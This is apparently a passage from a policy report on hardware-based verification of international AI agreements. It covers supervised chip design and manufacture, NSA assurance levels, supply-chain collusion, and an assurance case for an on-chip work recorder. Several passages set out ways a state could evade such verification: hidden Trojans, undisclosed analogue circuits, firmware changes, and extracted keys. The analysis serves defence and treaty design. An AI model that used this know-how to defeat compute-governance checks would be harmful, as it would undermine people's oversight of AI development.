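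Petrie and Aarne reply that the enclosure only has to make cheating cost more than it is worth. Cankaya argues similarly, assuming that the cheater wants to stay undetected. If q is the chance of detection, L the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating, cheating doesn't pay when

qL > G

As with altered chips, random inspections could deter a state that has to open thousands of boxes, but not a thief who needs to open only one. The threat of detection also does not deter a state that has decided to leave the agreement openly. Cankaya relies little on seals and mainly on guards, cameras and control over who enters.

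The inequality also assumes that a detected cheater is penalized. But a cheater can always blame a mismatch on a cosmic ray or a software bug, and either might be the real cause. Cankaya therefore wants tests to establish how often systems fail when no one is cheating, and an agreed procedure for investigating each failure, but leaves the procedure for others to work out.

### The computers that analyse the evidence

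The auditing environment has to run large AI models, so it needs fast, complicated chips of the kind that nobody can verify. Cankaya proposes splitting each side's equipment into a fast accelerator, which reruns the model, and a small trusted device, which gives the accelerator its inputs and compares its result with the Prover's claim. The accelerator never receives the Prover's claim, so a compromised accelerator can't just repeat it.

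The small device can be very simple. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research project that produced a device that checks a processor's work before letting any output through. The FPGA prototype took 3,543 lines of HDL source, which is short enough for experts to read in full, and Cankaya considers it small enough for formal verification.

Secrecy is harder to ensure than correctness here, because the Verifier's own machines handle the Prover's model and its customers' data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A malicious machine could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, since the other side would notice that no result came out. The parties would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate. But the whole environment might fit in three server racks, so guards can protect it far more closely than a data centre.

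As with Myst's smart cards, three sets of computers give little protection if their suppliers share a flaw. Because the environment handles only samples and does not need to work quickly, each side could use slower domestic chips to avoid a shared foundry. Cankaya would replace the environment with zero-knowledge proofs if they become efficient enough.

The samples can be tiny. Cankaya imagines 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model, and an audit that checks about 11,000 requests. If they all pass, the Verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. This limit still allows nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day. A month of clean audits would lower it to about 160,000 a day if the cheating were steady. However, the Verifier can only sample traffic that a tap has recorded, so the calculation doesn't cover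 requests that reached the model by another route, or data centres the Verifier doesn't know about.

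## Overseeing chips while they are designed and made

Taps and enclosures let a Verifier leave most of the accelerator unexamined, but a dishonest designer could still have given the chip more memory or speed than disclosed. Inspectors who followed the chip from its first draft to the finished package would be more likely to notice this. They could also require measures that work only before manufacture, such as banning standard cells that look alike or fixing the layout software's settings so that others can repeat the run.

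In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) model threats from chip design through manufacture and highlight the attacks with the greatest impact. They evaluate existing countermeasures and conclude that none gives enough protection by itself. They recommend defence in depth, in which several imperfect safeguards back one another up, with the strictest checks reserved for the products and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties could do the checking, and companies could share data in ways that protect their secrets. The aim is to let people, even geopolitical rivals, measure trust in hardware instead of assuming it.

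### What inspectors gain by being present

Supervising the foundry helps to show that a chip matches its design. A foundry prints a given layer of every chip from the same mask or a few copies of it, so inspectors who compare the masks with the layout cover the whole production run. This could protect against a cheater who alters a few dozen chips out of millions, which inspectors would almost certainly miss if they scanned only a sample of the chips. Mask patterns are also easier to inspect because they are usually four times as large as the patterns on the chip. However, the inspectors would have to be sure that the foundry never used other masks.

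Inspectors need the foundry's correction software and process data, which are valuable secrets, to tell tampering from the changes that foundries routinely make to a layout. Masks also don't fully determine a chip's doping, which is hard to see under a microscope. Doping depends partly on machine settings, so inspectors would have to follow the wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) through the factory. At leading foundries, production takes months and more than a thousand steps.

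None of this would have exposed the leaking multiply-accumulate unit, because the foundry made it as designed. Ilhan and colleagues' threat model includes the design stage, where inspectors could read each part of the source code as engineers add it and ask what it is for. They could also have the designer divide the chip into parts small enough for proof tools, which can't yet handle a whole accelerator.

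Supervision produces a record of how the design came about, but a competent saboteur will have an innocent explanation ready for every line. Supervision therefore doesn't replace a search for hidden functions. That search can't replace checks at the foundry either, so it is plausible that no single technique is enough.

### America's trusted foundries

The US Department of Defense has overseen the manufacture of its custom chips for more than 20 years. It set up a Trusted Access Program Office with the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2004, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The office bought access to IBM's chip factories. In 2015, IBM transferred the factories to GlobalFoundries, whose owner was an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government, so the department had to reconsider whom it trusted.

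The Pentagon has a rule for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. They must come from suppliers accredited by one of its agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, according to the text quoted by NDIA (2023), an association of defence contractors. Rambus, a company that sells chip technology, says accreditation can cover design, fabrication, packaging and testing, with requirements for people, facilities and computer systems.

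Accreditation is a judgement about an organisation, and it is useful to the Pentagon because American officials can vet the staff and visit the buildings. A rival state would have no reason to rely on it. Even for the Pentagon, accreditation covers little of the commercial industry. NDIA's *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group Team 4 White Paper* (2017) notes that the government accounts for very little of the demand for chips, which gives it little power over the leading foundries. The white paper proposes a new review process for approving commercial factories to make some military chips.

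The Pentagon now also looks for evidence about the chips themselves. A DoD instruction makes the department's head of research and engineering responsible for developing methods of "evidence-based assurance". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, the evidence can include security features, test results and information about suppliers.

### Three levels of assurance

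*DoD Microelectronics* (2022) is NSA's most detailed answer to how much evidence is enough. It defines hardware assurance as a level of confidence, supported by evidence, that an adversary hasn't given a chip unexpected characteristics or unintended behaviour. This definition covers malicious designs as well as malicious factories. NSA sets three levels of assurance, based on how much damage a failure would do, and describes the attacker each level must withstand.

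| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage if the system fails | Reduced capability, but essential operations continue | Grave, but backups are available | Extremely grave, possibly a threat to the government's existence |
| Access the attacker needs | One easy point, such as an uncleared American or a foreign-owned supplier | One difficult point, such as a cleared American or an isolated network, or several easy ones | Several difficult points |
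| Attacker's effort | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national programme |
| Attacker's technology | Publicly available | Not yet public, but likely to work | Feasible with investment |
| Effect of the attack | Disables or subverts the system on command | May only create a weakness for later use | May only degrade performance, with little control |

Each level includes the threats from the levels below. For the HDL source, Level 1 means protecting against one uncleared engineer, Level 2 adds one engineer with a security clearance, and Level 3 adds several people working on different parts of the design. In the factory, a foreign-owned company already counts as an easy point of access at Level 1. Level 3 includes several employees with different jobs who work together.

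NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, a list of the agency's reports, includes a separate review process at each level for blocks that the designer buys from other companies. SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Series on Protecting DOD Microelectronics From Adversary Influence* describes the Level 1 process as an engineering review to detect Trojans in blocks used in FPGAs.

NSA's guides for FPGAs show most clearly how trust in the designer varies by level. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), the Level 1 guide, covers tampered blocks and tampered design tools, but it doesn't count a change to the vendor's own chip during design as a threat. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the Level 2 guide, adds that threat and changes to the vendor's design software during its development. A Level 1 buyer therefore accepts the vendor's design without checking for sabotage. This is reasonable if the vendor is honest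 and an outsider would have to infiltrate the company, but not if the vendor is the suspect.

Ilhan and colleagues also propose tiers based on how critical a chip is, but NSA's experience suggests that assigning them could be difficult. In one of NSA's examples, an aircraft needs Level 3. Engineers start by putting every critical component at Level 3, then lower the level for some of them after an analysis. But two components must have the same level if they share an unfiltered connection or one trusts the other. Sabotaging a power distribution unit could bring down the aircraft, even if the unit is simple and holds no secrets.

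If two rival states put an accelerator's security module in the top tier, then under NSA's rule every circuit with an unfiltered connection to it belongs there too. In a GPU, that could be much of the chip. Tiers would therefore save little work unless the designer gave the module only a few narrow, filtered connections from the start.

### The guidance of August 2026

The NSA published its first guidance in this series for single-purpose chips (ASICs) on 25 August 2026. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that it consists of a catalogue of 18 threat categories and best practices for Level 1. Guides for the other two levels are still to come.

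An attacker could change the list of design requirements before anyone writes source code. According to Rambus, the threats continue through design software, third-party design blocks, HDL source, netlists, layout, wafer manufacture, testing, packaging, delivery and even the user documentation. Military programmes must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should do additional checks on any work those suppliers don't carry out. For the design, the guidance discusses limits on who can change files, controlled storage for them, and criteria each file must meet before engineers accept it.

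Sources differ on how strict the NSA's guidance is. PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* says the guidance requires source-code audits and a check of the layout after the designer has sent it to the foundry, and that buyers must treat third-party cryptographic blocks as untrusted. PQShield sells such blocks and benefits if customers want well-audited ones. The NSA's announcement, which IC News reprints, instead describes several options users can choose from.

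The guidance would leave out important parts of an AI accelerator. Rambus notes that the guidance mainly covers packages with a single die, whereas an H100 combines its processor with separate stacks of memory. It doesn't cover firmware, and it mostly treats confidentiality as a separate subject. A buyer who worries about leaked data or malicious updates would need checks beyond the guidance's recommendations.

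### When several stages work together

In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Maryland examine what attackers at different stages of production can achieve together. They divide a chip's life into eight stages, from first concept to disposal.

Rekhi and colleagues work through a case in which an attacker wants a chip to fail or leak secrets. The attacker could add a hidden circuit during design, manufacture, or integration, when engineers combine blocks from different suppliers. They rate the threat at 10 if the designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 if only the designer and integrator do, and 6 if only the integrator and manufacturer do. The designer is the most dangerous because they know the chip's internals and can choose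 a trigger that testers are very unlikely to hit. A manufacturer has to add circuits to a finished layout, which makes them easier to notice. The scores only rank the combinations and don't measure how much worse one is than another.

Rekhi and colleagues also argue that more conspirators can plant more Trojans, which makes it more likely that at least one survives. Suppose they plant n Trojans and each escapes inspection with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that at least one escapes is

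1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each Trojan independently has a 10% chance (e) of escaping inspection, the chance that at least one escapes rises from 10% with one Trojan to 27% with three. But the chance that all n Trojans escape is eⁿ, which falls from 10% to 0.1%. Adding Trojans therefore helps the attacker if the buyer removes whatever the inspectors find and uses the chip anyway, but hurts if a Verifier rejects the whole design after the first discovery.

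Collusion is more dangerous when it lets a Trojan pass through the gaps between checks. Suppose the designer of the leaking multiply-accumulate unit colludes with the company that tests the chips. The foundry is honest, so inspectors find that the silicon matches the layout. The test company truthfully reports that every total was correct, but doesn't mention that nobody watched the debug port. The buyer has two accurate reports, and neither covers the leak. Rekhi and colleagues treat testing as a critical stage for a similar reason, although nobody can insert a circuit during testing.

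A designer and a foundry can also exploit the small differences that inspectors accept between a layout and a chip. Write C ≈ D if the chip C matches the design D apart from such differences. Reviewers may have proved that the design obeys the policy (D ⊨ P), and inspectors may have confirmed that C ≈ D, but the chip could still break the policy. To rule this out, they need a stronger result:

D′ ⊨ P for every D′ ≈ D

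The designer could submit a design that obeys the policy but would stop doing so after one small change, and the foundry could make that change look like a routine adjustment. The people reviewing the source can prevent this by telling the inspectors which circuits each prohibition depends on, so that the inspectors accept no unexplained differences in them. In the multiply-accumulate unit, for example, those circuits would include the ones that keep the debug port closed. It is easy to overlook the need to share this information if one team reviews designs and another visits factories.

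NSA's levels allow for collusion, but they rank attacks that need several difficult points of access as the least likely. A government that controls the designer, the foundry and the test company may need little more than an order to carry out such an attack. Between rival states, Level 3 is therefore a more realistic starting point than Level 1, even if a chip's failure would do only moderate damage.

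When neither the designer nor the foundry can be trusted, buyers may have to go back to taking chips apart. *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a study for Cyberagentur, a German government agency that funds cybersecurity research, devotes a chapter to this case, mainly covering reverse engineering from the circuit board down to the netlist. Supervision is an alternative only if inspectors who aren't colluding with the designer or foundry are present at each stage and repeat the important tests on their own equipment.

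### What inspectors would learn

Inspectors who can do all this will also learn secrets worth billions of dollars. The source code reveals how a designer makes its chips fast, and the process data reveal how a foundry manufactures them reliably. Harack and colleagues expect companies and their governments to resist for this reason. Rekhi and colleagues point out that an offshore foundry has access to designs from customers worldwide, so an inspector in the factory might also see the secrets of companies not involved in the agreement.

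Giving a rival's inspectors access to the source is also dangerous because an inspector who finds an accidental flaw may have a reason to keep quiet and exploit it later.

A post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that whether verification is practical depends on how sensitive the information is. A scheme that works for road traffic data might be hopeless for state secrets or the recipe for Coca-Cola. The post adds that several potential AI agreements look about as verifiable as earlier agreements on similarly sensitive matters. Information about an advanced chip factory is probably much closer in sensitivity to the Coca-Cola recipe than to traffic data.

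Designers can already use logic locking to hide a design from the foundry. They add gates that make the chip work properly only after someone loads a secret key, which they do after manufacture. According to Rekhi and colleagues, researchers have found many ways to recover a locked design, especially with access to a working chip. Collusion makes this easier, because a customer can supply the working chip and a foundry can recognise circuits from other designs. Logic locking would also complicate an inspection, because the key changes what the circuit does. A Verifier who wants to know how the chip behaves would have to inspect the key as well.

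Ilhan and colleagues' proposal for privacy-preserving data sharing would let companies prove some things without publishing their files. One simple version could work as follows:

1. The designer gives a neutral authority a hash of the source, the netlist and the layout as soon as each is finished.
2. The foundry gives the authority a hash of the layout it received.
3. The authority compares the two layout hashes. If they match, the foundry received the layout that the designer declared, and the authority hasn't had to open it.
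4. For the most critical blocks, the authority's staff read the files on an isolated computer at the designer's offices. Only their verdict leaves the room.

The hashes take almost no effort to produce and prevent the designer from showing inspectors one design and sending the foundry another. But inspectors can't use them to learn what a design does or to confirm that the foundry used the file it received. For a secret design, the designer could in principle supply a zero-knowledge proof that it obeys a published rule, though hiding the design would make this even more work than an ordinary proof.

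Companies are developing a commercial version of these records. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes digital signatures that link the design files, the manufacturing records and the finished chip, with independent auditors to check them. SEMI presents this as a way to prevent anyone from inserting Trojans. It could stop someone from swapping a file or a chip, but a Trojan already in the original source would still receive valid signatures.

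### How far anyone has tried it

Rival states don't appear to have jointly supervised the production of an advanced chip. The closest precedent for a neutral authority may be a centre that the Chinese company Huawei opened in Banbury, England, in 2010. British staff with security clearances examined the source code of Huawei's telephone-network equipment there. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British cybersecurity officials oversaw it.

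In 2018 and 2019, the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre's staff couldn't confirm that the code they read was the code Huawei had used to build the software in British networks. A distrusted vendor may be willing to open its source code in return for access to a market, as Huawei was. But the centre had difficulty matching even software to its source code, which can be done without microscopes.

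Governments that distrust foreign chip suppliers have mostly responded by excluding them. ZDNet Korea's *미국, 중국 반도체 '국가 안보 위협' 규정…"국내도 대비해야"* reports that the United States proposed in February 2026 to restrict federal purchases of products with Chinese chips, citing the risk of backdoors and malicious firmware. According to the proposal, these risks are harder to identify once a chip is in a finished product.

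Russia has turned to what it calls trusted electronics. In Kommersant's *Новое качество микросхем*, the engineer Leonid Kessarinsky says that before 2022, Russian power stations and factories ran on sealed foreign equipment that was always online, under contracts that forbade them to look inside. When the suppliers left, few people knew what the equipment contained. Russia's programme aims to give its own users confidence in such systems, and it wouldn't give a foreign government any assurance.

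Even with an agreement, chips with stronger security would take years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to five years, including the time for them to replace most of the existing stock. Baker and colleagues add that changing a whole AI chip's supply chain for its security features goes against commercial incentives, and that fixing those features properly might mean replacing millions of chips.

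A small security chip with a published design, made on an old production line, would be a more realistic place to start. The foundry would risk less by letting inspectors in, because its competitors mastered the same process long ago.

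## What a satisfactory guarantee for an AI accelerator would require

A small, inspectable security chip would be enough for some users and useless to others, depending on what they want guaranteed. Most want correct outputs, secrecy for their models and data, or an accurate record of what a chip has been doing.

### Matching the guarantee to its purpose

For correct outputs, write F(x) for the result that the agreed program should produce from an input x. A checking device receives an answer y and a proof π, and should satisfy

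Accept(x, y, π) → y = F(x)

except with a tiny probability. This is a rule about the checking device and the program. It doesn't mention the accelerator, so nobody has to trust the accelerator's design.

Secrecy is more demanding. Non-interference, the rule that secrets never affect public outputs, needs exceptions for what the chip may reveal, such as an encrypted reply and its length. Call these r(p, s), where p stands for the public inputs and s for the secrets. If O(p, s) is everything an outsider can observe, the chip should satisfy

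r(p, s) = r(p, s′) → O(p, s) = O(p, s′)

for all p, s and s′. An outsider then learns nothing beyond what r allows. This rule covers every circuit that can influence an output, so the user has to trust the design or put the accelerator in a sealed box with a trusted device at the exit. To leave the accelerator very little room to hide secrets in its replies, that device would also have to confirm that each reply was exactly what the program prescribes, encrypt it and send it at a fixed time.

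For a truthful account, let W be the work a chip has done and L the work listed in its log. Two things have to be true:

- L ⊆ W: everything in the log really happened.
- W ⊆ L: everything that happened is in the log.

A proof of computation can establish that an untrusted chip did all the recorded work (L ⊆ W). Whether the chip did only the recorded work (W ⊆ L) depends on every circuit that could do unrecorded work, so the Verifier has to trust the design of those circuits or show that the recorded work used the chip's whole capacity. The designer may have understated that capacity, so the Verifier needs a separate estimate of it. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones to get a rough figure. For a precise figure, inspectors could scan the circuits to find how much work they can do per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

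Trusting even one party saves a lot of work. Baker and colleagues point out that a Verifier who trusts a chip's own performance counters doesn't need outside sensors to estimate the chip's computing, and that users who write their own code have less reason to worry about malicious code. A rival state usually can't trust the counters or write the code that runs on the chip.

### What an assurance case contains

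Engineers of aircraft and other critical systems often use an assurance case to set out their reasons for trusting a system. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a standard for drawing such cases, which defines one as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence". The engineers start with a top claim about what the system will do and break it down into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

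*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds side-claims, which state the conditions that make a step in the argument valid. For example, a proof may count only if the proof software is reliable. The paper spells out these conditions because they are often the main source of remaining doubt. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false.

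Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. With attestation, for example, the signed report is the evidence, and the further claim that the firmware is harmless needs its own argument.

To judge how well evidence E supports a claim C, they consider measures such as the logarithm of

P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)

This ratio compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose a multiply-accumulate unit is claimed to have no hidden leak, and it passes a trillion random tests. A clean unit would always pass, but a unit with a leak that needs a specific 64-bit trigger would almost always pass too, so the ratio is very close to 1 and the tests provide almost no evidence for the claim. If inspectors open 300 randomly chosen chips and find no alterations, the ratio is about 20 in favor of the claim that no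 chips were altered, compared with the claim that one in 100 was.

### A case for an accelerator that reports to a rival

Suppose a state, the Prover, designs and operates its own accelerators and has promised a rival, the Verifier, that the accelerators will record all their work. Each chip contains a small block called the recorder. An instruction can reach the arithmetic circuits only through a gate, which the recorder opens after logging the instruction.

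At the end of each job, the recorder signs the log and advances a counter that can only go up, so a missing log leaves a gap in the numbers. Baker and colleagues propose a counter like this, which could work by burning tiny fuses, and another that advances every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The Verifier sends a new random number with each request, as in Nvidia's attestation.

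The case has a top claim, that all work on the Prover's declared accelerators appears in the logs the Verifier receives, and eight sub-claims. It assumes that the cryptography is sound and that some other method, such as satellite images or intelligence, will reveal undeclared data centres.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The written property is complete | Both sides list possible ways to cheat and write a rule against each; outside experts look for gaps | The list leaves out no important kind of work |
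| The Prover has disclosed everything that can affect the property | HDL source, layout, all firmware, debug circuits and analogue parts; scans that reveal no unexplained circuits | Inspectors would recognise an unexplained circuit |
| The design satisfies the property | A proof that the recorder works, and another that no circuit can bypass the gate | The model behind the proofs includes every relevant signal |
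| The silicon matches the source | Equivalence proofs; comparisons of the layout with masks and opened chips | No alteration is invisible in the pictures |
| The evidence covers every chip | A register of all chips; random samples; a quick test of each chip | The Prover can't predict or influence the sample |
| Tools and evaluators are independent | Each side repeats the proofs and scans with its own software, equipment and staff | The two sets of tools have no common flaw |
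| The checks protect trade secrets | Files stay on the designer's premises, and only agreed results leave | Those results are too short to carry a valuable secret |
| The guarantee survives updates and repairs | Both sides sign each update after repeating the affected proofs; inspectors attend repairs | Nobody can switch off the signature check |

The first five sub-claims establish that every chip satisfied the property when the inspectors finished, and the last establishes that the chips still do later. Independent tools give the Verifier a reason to believe the evidence, and protection for trade secrets gives the Prover a reason to supply it.

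### Removing one sub-claim at a time

A design can satisfy every written rule and still allow evasion if the rules are incomplete. Suppose the rules only require the recorder to log the circuits that multiply matrices. The Prover could then train a model on the chip's general-purpose circuits, which would be several times slower but would leave no record. According to *ATLAS* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding threats to chips, security verification has no standard set of rules and depends largely on engineers thinking of the threats. The tool draws on public catalogues of known weaknesses, which are unlikely to include a new way to evade an AI agreement.

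The Prover could include an analogue circuit that briefly lowers the recorder's voltage, so that a counter fails to advance, and leave that circuit out of its files. A proof about the HDL source would not cover the circuit. Undisclosed startup firmware could do similar damage by running before the recorder is ready.

Without a proof about the design, the Verifier might have every file and still overlook a debug command that holds the gate open. Bloomfield and Rushby note that in some safety work, engineers treat even disabled debugging code as hazardous, because a fault could make it run. The same caution makes sense for debug circuits. The rule to prove is that no instruction passes without a log entry. Because this rule is about single runs, a proof for the source also covers any netlist that correctly refines it, unlike a proof of non-interference.

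**The proof does not show that the chip matches the source.** A foundry under the Prover's control could add a wire that bypasses the gate. The proof would still be valid for the source, but it would not apply to the manufactured chip.

If inspections don't cover every chip, the Prover could let inspectors open honest chips and do its secret work on altered ones. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster that mixes honest and altered chips, in which the altered chips exchange data without logging it, or a malicious host processor sends unlogged instructions. One remedy is for honest chips to work only with chips that present a certificate signed by the Verifier.

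A quick test of every chip would also help. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes measuring each device's power use and examining the suspicious ones more closely. The paper's examples are small controllers in drones, so the method might not work as well on accelerators, which have far more circuits drawing power at once.

**Shared tools.** If both states buy their proof software from the same company, one flaw could make both accept a false proof.

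**Without protection for trade secrets**, the top claim could still be true, but the designer would probably refuse to hand over the files, and the Verifier could no longer establish most of the other sub-claims. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of auditor. Fixed software tests reveal little secret information, but whoever writes them must foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up on what they find but can't forget it afterwards. AI auditors could also follow up, and the parties could then wipe the AI's memory. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough to do this. Both states would also have to trust the AI auditor and the computer it runs on.

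**The Prover must not control changes to the chip after inspection.** Otherwise, it could pass an inspection in January and in February install firmware that disables the recorder. Baker and colleagues note that chips often include an option to switch off the signature check on firmware, and that vendors' attempts to remove such options have had exploitable flaws. Leaving the option out of the design would be safer. Baker and colleagues also note that engineers often can't fix flaws in startup firmware after manufacture, as happened with Apple's chips. A similar flaw in the recorder could mean replacing the chips.

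### The case for tamper-evident chips

How hard each sub-claim is to establish depends on the opponent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. It rates physical inspections as currently deployable. Circuits that count a chip's operations, the closest match to the recorder, still require research and have no working prototype. Ansari cautions that these are one author's ratings based on public sources, so secret work may be further along.

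NSA's levels of assurance start from the damage a failure would do. Ansari instead divides attackers into three tiers by their resources.

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Suggested standard |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-resourced groups outside government | Extracting keys by measuring power use or emissions; disturbing the voltage | Cheating costs more than complying |
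| States | Rewiring chips with ion beams; reverse engineering; backdoors added during design or manufacture | Cheating leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari argues that a state could break into a few chips but couldn't afford to rewire thousands one by one. Hardware can therefore be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work in a similar way. IAEA inspectors keep accounts of declared nuclear material, visit sites and monitor them remotely, which can't physically stop a government from diverting uranium but can make secret diversion risky.

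Others worry that one altered chip may be enough. Harack and colleagues gave the example of a chip that lets an outsider into a group of machines sharing unencrypted data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how someone could extract a chip's secret key and use it to report a false location. Someone could also extract the recorder's key and use it to impersonate a chip. Unaltered chips might then accept the impostor as a partner and send it data, which it could pass on to machines that keep no logs.

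The nuclear comparison helps show when each side is right. IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, because a smaller loss wouldn't be enough for a bomb. Large training runs have a similar threshold. At 40% of their rated speed, about 8,000 H100s would need a year to perform 10^26 operations. If the Prover had altered that many in a stock of 4 million, a random sample of about 1,500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, assuming the inspectors recognised it. Stealing a model has no such threshold, because a thief who gets one copy can make more. Ansari acknowledges this difference from nuclear material, and adds that chips don't emit radiation that border detectors could pick up.

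Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for detecting large, secret training runs on altered chips, but too weak for protecting a valuable model. It also does nothing about a dishonest designer, because a backdoor in the original design involves no tampering. Ansari considers a backdoor that spreads through a whole production run the more serious threat from states. The sub-claim that the design satisfies the property needs a stricter standard than the sub-claims about individual chips, because a mistake about the design affects every chip.

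### Why one overall probability would mislead

A government might want to reduce the whole case to one number, such as a 95% probability that the logs are accurate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of an argument that an AI model wouldn't enable serious cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required being about 99.3% confident in each component, which they thought would be extremely difficult to achieve.

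The recorder's case also has seven sub-claims that all have to hold, leaving aside the one about trade secrets. Suppose experts are 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If they aren't, it can lie anywhere in the range

7 × 0.95 − 6 = 0.65 ≤ P(all seven hold) ≤ 0.95

The lower limit applies if no two sub-claims ever fail together, and the upper limit if they always fail together, for instance because all the doubt is about one shared assumption. The same expert judgements can therefore lead to 65%, 70% or 95%.

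A shared assumption has the opposite effect when two pieces of evidence support the same sub-claim. Suppose two teams search the design, and each has a 5% chance of missing a backdoor. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.25%. If they rely on the same faulty solver, it could be as high as 5%. Treating dependent evidence as independent can thus lower the overall probability too much in one part of the case and raise it too much in another.

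Barrett and colleagues note that even quite separate safeguards may share a budget, a team or a source of information. They also note that in this kind of calculation, adding any uncertain sub-claim lowers the total, so a more thorough case can look weaker than a careless one. A further problem is that a Prover who has read the case will attack the sub-claim with the weakest support.

Specialists disagree about whether such numbers are useful. Graydon and Holloway of NASA showed in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) that proposed methods could give implausible results, and they found little evidence that any of them was trustworthy in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simple multiplication for general use. They developed a method that treats sub-claims differently depending on how they are related, and they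 say it avoids the problems Graydon and Holloway found. Even so, they want reviewers to check the logic first, then search for defeaters, and only then estimate probabilities.

Both words and numbers can mislead when used to express risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted "fair chance" differently. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

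For the recorder, a list of shared assumptions would be more useful than a total. A flaw in the proof software, for example, could undermine the proof about the design, the comparison with the silicon and the checks on every update. With that list, the Verifier could decide to spend its money on a second, unrelated solver instead of opening another thousand chips.

Evidence from people is also valuable because it doesn't depend on the microscopes or the solvers. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work as separate layers of verification, though they say how well the first two work depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. Altering 8,000 chips would probably involve many people, but a backdoor in the design might need only a few engineers, so the Verifier would be less likely to hear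 about it.
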